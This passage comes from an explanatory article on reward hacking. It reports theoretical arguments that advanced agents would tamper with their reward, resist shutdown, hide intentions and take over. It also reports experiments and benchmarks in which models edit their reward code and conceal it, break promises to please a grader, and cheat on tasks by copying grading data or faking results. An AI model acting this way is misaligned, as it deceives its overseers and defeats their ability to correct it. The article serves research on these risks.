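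That study used GPT-4 as a judge but did not train the policies on its verdicts. The other two studies optimized against reward models, so none of the three shows where the peak lies when a language-model judge supplies the training score. The optimizer's curse applies to judges as it does to any imperfect grader, but a formula fitted to reward models may not hold for them.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

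Over-optimizing a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how quickly the probability of a gap falls as the gap gets larger.

Developers usually try to prevent large errors with a KL penalty. They train the policy to maximize the reward minus a multiple of its divergence from the starting policy. They hope that keeping the policy close to familiar answers will keep it where the reward model is accurate. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their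 training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. With such errors, a policy can raise its average reward without limit, while barely increasing the divergence, by producing a tiny fraction of answers with enormous grading errors.

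Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, which is heavy-tailed. The starting policy gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises the average reward by at least 10, and its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15. If the new policy instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-x}$, the divergence would be about 10 in either case, because errors that large would be almost impossible under the starting policy.

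In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all of the policy's answers are as good or bad as they were before. If the true value has a light tail, its average therefore stays close to the starting policy's, however high the reward goes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The change would be large under a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$ term in the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. That term would be about 100,000 in the first version and 100 million in the second, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

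The theorem shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may find others. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. They searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated and found no dramatic examples. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so larger errors may exist elsewhere. A grader with a fixed maximum score has no heavy tail, but a policy can still game it, as happened with the accept-or-reject verifier that Moya and colleagues studied.

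If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. This seems to conflict with the peaks that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality, so that the answers the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad.

One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Let the true value of answers be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers between $-1$ and 1 it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The tails are light, and the errors average 0 at every level of quality. If a developer accepts only answers that score at least 1, their average true value is about 0.74. Raising the bar to 3 lowers it to about 0.34, because a mediocre answer with a lucky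 error is now much more common than an excellent one. (Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to 0 as the bar keeps rising. It actually creeps up towards 1, the best true value in the noisy range, but it still never grows without limit.)

### Biases that a policy already knows about

In all these experiments, optimization has to find the grader's errors by chance. A language model might instead have learned about them in advance, since researchers publish the weaknesses of reward models and later models train on the publications. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created this situation deliberately in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor, and trained a model on fake articles and memos that attributed these biases to real reward models.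 This taught the model about the biases but did not make it exploit them.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, partly by reinforcement learning on a simulated reward model with those biases. The model also began to exploit the other five, although no training had rewarded it for doing so. It also acted on new biases that it learned about from a news article in its prompt. In one test, an article claimed that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks, and the model put a needless code block into an answer about solar panels.

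The experiment shows that a policy can exploit an error that it didn't discover through its own optimization. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because the biases were fictional and the training was designed to produce it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy in this adversarial way, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

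## The argument that an advanced agent would seize its own reward

Theorists have also considered the extreme case of a policy that manipulates its grader, in which an agent understands the process that delivers its reward and can change it. They argue that such an agent would take control of its reward, and that keeping control would bring it into conflict with people.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the rest of its world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the device. The world produces an observation, the device runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware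 that delivers its reward.

They compare four agents, all based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment that fits its experience. AIXI gives simpler environments a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit in the program that describes the environment. No real computer could run AIXI, so the comparison concerns ideal planners.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
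|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward included in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal is met, preferably soon | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use |

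The reinforcement learning agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step on average. Ring and Orseau assume that honest work would earn at most 1 if there were no box, so not using it earns at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

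$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

With an average reward of 0.6, the required confidence is about 71%. The goal-seeking agent may need much less, because every step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can fake success in three, 0.8% confidence is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns by ruling out possible environments, so it gains little from faking its own observations. A faked observation rules out very few environments, since any environment with a delusion box could have produced it. To learn more, the agent needs observations from outside that it couldn't have predicted. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent and expect a learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking design may suit a general AI best. But such an agent has no reason to do the work people want, and some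 of the experiments it would learn most from could harm people.

The reference article *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. Bill Hibbard responds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by proposing to compute an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations.

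### Two explanations of the same reward

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent is designed to maximize the number in its observations. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) is about how an agent might come to pursue that number when its designers meant to reward something else. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter summarized it for general readers in The Decoder.

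The argument assumes that the specification problem is solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect this reward. Two hypotheses fit all of its experience. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number in the camera's image. More experience of the same kind can't distinguish them, because the two numbers have always been the same.

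The agent can test whether its reward depends on the box's display or the camera's image by holding a card reading "1" between the two. Its reward becomes 1 whatever the box displays, so it rejects the box hypothesis and goes on to maximize what the camera sees. The experiment could not have supported the box hypothesis, because the software reads only the camera's image.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this behaviour because it suggests that a better specification would prevent it. Here the agent tampers with the grader's inputs even though the specification is perfect. The same reasoning applies if the agent tampers with the wire behind the camera or the memory cell that stores the reward.

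### The six assumptions

Cohen gives six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
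4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough choice of actions, some plan would probably give it enough power to secure its reward against interference.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it could win.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two turn tampering into a conflict with people.

To support the first assumption, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to work out what earns reward. Everitt and colleagues add that people can easily see how tampering would raise a reward, and they find no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see this too. Cohen does not consider the second assumption inevitable, since he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary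 progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI systems, calls the argument a "limiting-case analysis". The description is fair because the assumptions apply to agents above some level of capability that the argument doesn't specify.

### What one test is worth

An agent needs very little suspicion that the camera hypothesis is true before a test becomes worthwhile. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per step and the agent cares about the next 1,000 steps, so if it never tests it collects 600. Now suppose it spends the first step holding up the card. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card pays 1 on that step and on each of the other 999, for a total of 1,000. If the box hypothesis is true, the card pays nothing, and the agent goes back to work and collects 599.4. Let $p$ be the probability of the camera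 hypothesis. The test is worth taking if

$$1000p + 599.4(1-p) > 600$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 0.0015, or one in 670. A failed test costs 0.6, while a successful one gains 400. The threshold is far below Ring and Orseau's 71% because their calculation compares using the box with not using it, and leaves out the option of trying it once.

With $N$ steps instead of 1,000, the threshold is

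$$p > \frac{0.6}{0.4N + 0.6}$$

| Steps the agent cares about | Probability needed to justify a test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% |

An agent that cares only about its next reward will therefore test the camera hypothesis only if it thinks the hypothesis is more likely than not, while a very far-sighted agent will test it even if it thinks it very unlikely.

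### From tampering to conflict with people

Once the card is in place, the agent receives the maximum reward at every step and can lose reward only if something removes the card or stops the agent. Ring and Orseau reach the same point by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible change is replacement by a program that always sets the reward to 0. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement learning agent can still watch for threats because it has to replace only the reward and not its other observations, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to use the box.

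Cohen and Hutter go further, arguing that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera will record a 1 forever. More energy could always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. If it won, people would have none left for growing food. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen put the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%.

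One of the interviewers objected that an agent could do something much smaller, such as sealing off its surroundings or editing its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so this would be a poor way to keep getting reward. The agent might edit its memory, but it would also have to stop people from undoing the edit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) further concludes that an agent expecting shutdown would hide its intention to tamper until it had a workable plan to take over, so people might see only good behaviour until then.

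Such a plan is worthwhile only if the agent gives enough weight to future reward. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that people may shut down at any step, with a fixed probability, unless it first takes permanent control. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and a failed attempt to take control ends in immediate shutdown. The returns are then the same as for the machine in the world-model example, which had a 1% chance of breaking at each step. With a discount rate of 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time, but with a discount rate of 0.9 it has to succeed 92% of the time.

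Tampering lowers both thresholds. If honest work yields a reward of only 0.6 per step and control would let the agent give itself 1, the required chances of success fall to 30% and 55%. The paper contrasts this kind of agent with an aligned one, whose reward function heavily penalizes seizing power. But if the penalty arrives through the camera and the agent has learned the camera hypothesis, the penalty deters it only while people control the camera.

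*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes the same incentives. An optimal agent resists shutdown if shutdown yields no reward and continuing is worth more than zero, and it rewires its reward if doing so yields more than any honest course of action. These conclusions follow almost directly from the paper's assumptions about rewards. The paper also shows that an optimal agent could cause a catastrophe, by adding a valuable resource that the agent can reach only by causing one. This proves that such environments can exist, but it doesn't establish that the real world is like them.

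Turner and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect power-seeking by working out conditions under which it is optimal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) interprets their result as being about keeping options open, since an agent with more options can do better at many different objectives. But showing that an agent would benefit from more options falls far short of showing that it could defeat everyone who objects.

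The claim that the agent would take every available joule needs more than the six assumptions. Over 1,000 steps, cutting the risk of losing all reward from one in a million to one in ten million raises the expected total by only about 0.0009 of one step's reward. Cohen argues that even a tiny gain is enough, because using energy doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless its designers make it do so, and it isn't clear how they could. But he also says that an agent almost certain of maximum reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer, in case something went wrong. The same caution would rule out any expansion that carried even a small risk to the agent. It would therefore take all available energy only if it had a very long horizon and could expand at almost no risk to itself.

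The interviewers also pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that several advanced AIs might restrain each other. Cohen agrees that taking over is hard, but doubts that other AIs would prevent it. If those AIs also want to control their own rewards, the most advanced agent can offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could share the same defences against asteroids and people. Designers could give the agents goals that make one gain when the other loses, but Cohen expects the balance to collapse as soon as either gets an advantage.

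His reply assumes that the guards also plan for reward and that they believe the offer. A guard that didn't plan for reward, or that expected the stronger agent to break its promise, would have a reason to raise the alarm.

### How much bias would prevent a test

Cohen's own counterexample to the third assumption is an agent that plays chess. The intended hypothesis is that winning brings reward. The alternative is that the agent is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards the agent when the simulation records a win. The alternative is so much more complicated that a rational agent would not spend time on it, and it is hard to see how the agent could test it through its chess moves.

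The threshold for a test suggests how much more complicated the alternative has to be for the agent not to test it. If the agent's prior works like AIXI's, a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely, which is just enough to stop an agent that cares about 1,000 steps from testing it. For an agent that cares about a million steps, the difference has to be about 20 bits. In chess, describing a planet and a computer takes far more than that. But an agent that does useful work in the world may already need a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds few bits. Neural networks don't have an explicit prior of this kind, and nobody can yet measure their bias in bits, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

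Designers might try to create the bias through training. One interviewer suggested occasionally holding cards in front of the camera and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal for this, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid. A modified camera hypothesis would then still fit the evidence, with reward equal to what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This version is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks enough changes of this kind might make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis. He would like researchers to find out.

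Designers could also give the agent the correct reward while the card is in place. But the correct number would have to reach the agent from the box by a second route, and the agent could form the same hypothesis about that route.

If the agent settles on the box hypothesis, it pursues whatever the box measures. With the magic box this is good by definition, although the agent might still seek power to make sure things go well. In a more realistic version, a person types in how satisfied they are. An agent convinced that its reward comes from the person's satisfaction would have a reason not to take over, because the person might not like it.

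### When a test is too expensive

In the worked example, the agent loses only 0.6 from a failed test, but it could lose much more if people notice the test. Suppose that holding up the card also brings a 1% chance that people permanently shut the agent down immediately afterwards. The minimum probability of the camera hypothesis that justifies a test then rises from 0.15% to about 1.7%. With a 10% chance of shutdown, it is about 17%, and with a 40% chance, the agent must already be almost certain of the hypothesis. Monitoring can therefore strongly discourage testing, even if it catches most tests too late to prevent them.

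Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that takes little effort, and may not even need to run one. If the software once misreads a 6 on the display as an 8, and the agent can see the display in some other way, it can learn whether its reward follows the number displayed or the number the software read. Designers would have to prevent such accidents as well as deliberate tests.

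The agent also has to receive rewards to run this test. Many systems learn from rewards in training but receive none in use, so they would learn nothing then from holding up a card. Cohen expects such agents to be less useful for some work, because they can't find out from experience that they have misunderstood a task. He gives the example of an agent trained on a video game in which the star it has to reach is always on the right. When the star appears on the left, an agent that still receives rewards can try one direction and correct itself, while an agent without them has to guess. Continued reward is therefore useful to developers, but it also lets the agent run the experiment with the card.

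### Agents that plan for reward

The argument also assumes that an agent chooses its actions to get reward, which training with rewards does not guarantee. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reward changes the network that produced an action, but that the trained network need not come to value reward itself. His essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. Cohen's agent models where its reward comes from, so it is at least partly outside the essay's scope.

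In his reply, Cohen returns to the series of video games. An agent that learns each new goal as it plays must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. Cohen calls that observation the reward. Because the reward has to arrive through some physical process, the agent can interfere with it. In his terms, a chess program that "just wants to win" is an agent completely convinced that reward comes from winning. Much of Turner's objection then amounts to claiming that training produces a strong bias, which would violate the third assumption.

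Critics answer that an agent can understand where reward comes from without pursuing it. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. A video game player may study the score closely but have no interest in raising it by cheating. Such agents use reward to learn how to reach goals they already have, and the experiment with the card wouldn't convince them that their goal had always been the camera's number. Defenders of the argument respond that an agent's deeper motives don't matter if it keeps revising its idea of success to match the reward it observes. This is true of an agent that does so, but a player who wants an honest score doesn't redefine success as whatever raises the score.

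The interviewers raised human evolution as another possible counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow and getting its data only from real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in simulated situations before they occurred. How far this answers the objection depends on whether training produces agents that plan for reward. But even an agent with other goals might seize control of its reward to stop further training from changing those goals.

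## Whether trained models pursue the grade

The agents in these arguments plan for reward from the start. A language model instead begins reinforcement learning with habits learned from predicting text, and the scores only adjust them. It could end up pursuing the grade, or just having a collection of habits that earned good grades during training. Experiments since 2024 have begun to show which happens.

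### What an update reinforces

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward changes the computations a network performs. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens the computations that find rubbish and pick it up. The button played no part in the robot's decisions, so the update does not strengthen any tendency to press it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and produce a robot that no longer cleans up.

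If the robot pressed the button by accident while still exploring, however, the update would make pressing more likely, so Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict the consequences. His conclusion depends partly on what an agent happens to try during training.

Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Training, Turner argues, selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. No one can tell from the scores which of the two the robot has learned to pursue.

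The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner about how far this applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about their dispute, Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for systems that search for the action with the highest predicted reward. A language model trained with policy gradients has no such search built in, so whether it pursues reward depends on what its training reinforced.

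### Why training might favour a model of the grader

Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent early in reinforcement learning would have no concept of reward, so the update would have no reasoning about reward to strengthen. But a language model's pretraining data already includes text about rewards, graders and test suites. If the model sometimes infers what the tests are likely to check, and those attempts score better, the update strengthens that reasoning.

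Turner's essay also mentions a reason why a habit of working out what earns reward might prevail over others. When training covers many kinds of task, this habit is reinforced by all of them, while each specialized skill is reinforced only by its own tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reinforcement learning is the main cause of this habit. They reason that tracking the grader reliably scores well under almost any reward function, so more reinforcement learning should produce more of the habit.

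Training favours a habit of doing what the grader rewards only if that habit raises the score. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 coding tasks. In 950 of them the tests reward what the user asked for, and in the other 50 they reward something else, such as the spelling mistake that some of the Qwen Team's tests required. A policy that always does what the user wants passes 950 tasks, and one that always does what the grader rewards passes all 1,000. The updates on those 50 tasks favour the second policy. If the graders were right on all 1,000 tasks, both policies would score the same and training would favour neither. Faulty graders can therefore teach a model to pay attention to graders, as well as teaching it particular cheats.

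Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, call this tendency reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker might value the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The definition covers both, so it is broader than Turner's notion of a reward optimizer.

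Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might mark difficult tests as "skip" out of habit, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeker might never cheat, because it believes its grader rewards honest work. It would then behave identically to a model that simply does what its developers want.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But the researchers chose their transcripts by hand, and a model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

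Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't pursue the grade if it chose that style because it thought it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by finetuning it, which means training it further. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, such as one in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a certain style of code. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and the researchers finetuned the model under test on them. The documents described only what the grader and others prefer, because if they had also described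 how AI models behave, the model might have copied that behaviour without trying to satisfy the grader.

The beliefs were about three choices in Python programming where neither option is better. Programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, use single or double quotation marks, and write code that handles errors quietly or code that stops when something goes wrong.

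Giving the model one new belief at a time did not work. In a trial run, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to help its users might be told that graders like comprehensions and infer that users do too.

The solution was to give the model two conflicting preferences at once. In one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that some other party $D$, such as the users, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In a second copy the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

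$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be about 0 for a model that ignored both the grader and the users, and negative for one that followed the users.

If a model already uses a feature nearly all the time, the rate can rise only slightly, so a gap in percentage points can understate a strong effect. For most comparisons the researchers therefore used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of using a feature and the probability of not using it. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

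### The gap over a training run

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from a run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without any safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The four parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and compared the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

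The average gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while gaps among those three, such as between users and leadership, stayed near zero. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations. It was smaller on the other two, which included realistic programming exercises, and the gap may have shrunk slightly for some pairs of parties.

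Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither adequately explained the change.

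Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader to earn reward, as the selection argument predicts.

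### Honesty that depends on the grader

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The test was a programming task that the model could not finish without a certain file-editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

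| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents stating that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference when the grader was said to reward completion. When the grader was said to reward honesty instead, the rate fell to 9%, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against lying, reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and planned to make the promise and break it.

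The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises and honesty made the model more honest in general. This doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions. That difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify figures in a regulatory report.

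These results support the view that reinforcement learning can produce a model that tracks its grader. But they don't show that the late checkpoint was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both completed the task and satisfied the grader, so the model never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward.

### Checking the measurement

To check that their method doesn't find a preference for graders in every model, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users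 by 81 points.

On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. The explanation is plausible and fits the fact that this version favoured users more than the original model did, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

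A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

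The method has other weaknesses. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Finetuning may also change more about the model than its beliefs. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable.

### From flattery to editing the reward

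Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) comes closer to Turner's question because it let a model edit its own reward. Researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and later tasks rewarded changing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then gave the model a final task it had not been trained on, in which it could access a copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

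The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering substantially but did not stop it, while ordinary harmlessness training had no significant effect.

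The researchers made tampering easier to observe by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private space in which to plan. The model tampered about once in 730 trials. Turner takes this low rate as support for his view, since a reward optimizer with access to its reward function should have tampered almost every time. He has since said he would change his mind if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning interfered with the reward signal itself and chose a higher signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time in varied settings.

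But a low rate is less reassuring during training than afterwards. Over a million similar episodes, a model that tampered this often would do so about 1,370 times. If each case earned the maximum reward, the training updates would make tampering more likely, as they would for a robot that pressed its button by accident. Anthropic's experiment measured how often the model tampered before any such reinforcement.

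In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied later coding environments of the kind used to train the company's products. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarizes their finding that a model could go on from hacking its rewards to other misbehavior, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. The model's misalignment scores rose on all six evaluations. The researchers had first finetuned it on synthetic documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

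### How often models cheat

Most studies of cheating count how often a model takes an opportunity to cheat, without examining its motive. These opportunities are usually in the task given in the prompt, so the rates measure task gaming and not what happened during training.

Thaman tested 13 models on office-like work such as searching logs and building data pipelines. The tasks could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, and the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With samples of this size, an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

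In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight steps, but o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it in two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty one with invented results.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mostly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of its tasks, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association but not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

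None of these models is newer than Claude Opus 4.5. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones in September 2026. Each agent task creates an expectation of honest work, includes a clue to a shortcut, and defines one or more actions as cheating. In one task, set in a tournament, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's hidden data leads to a file with the coordinates. Trying to open the file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue does not. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

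The AI safety company Gray Swan has since published a third set of rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, over 25 scenarios. One cheat in 25 runs would be 4%, so the 0.8% figure must average repeated runs or partial scores. Three models appear in both rankings.

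| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

In both rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models, but the order of those two differs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that several models with published weights were also among the worst in Gray Swan's tests.

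### Why the rates differ

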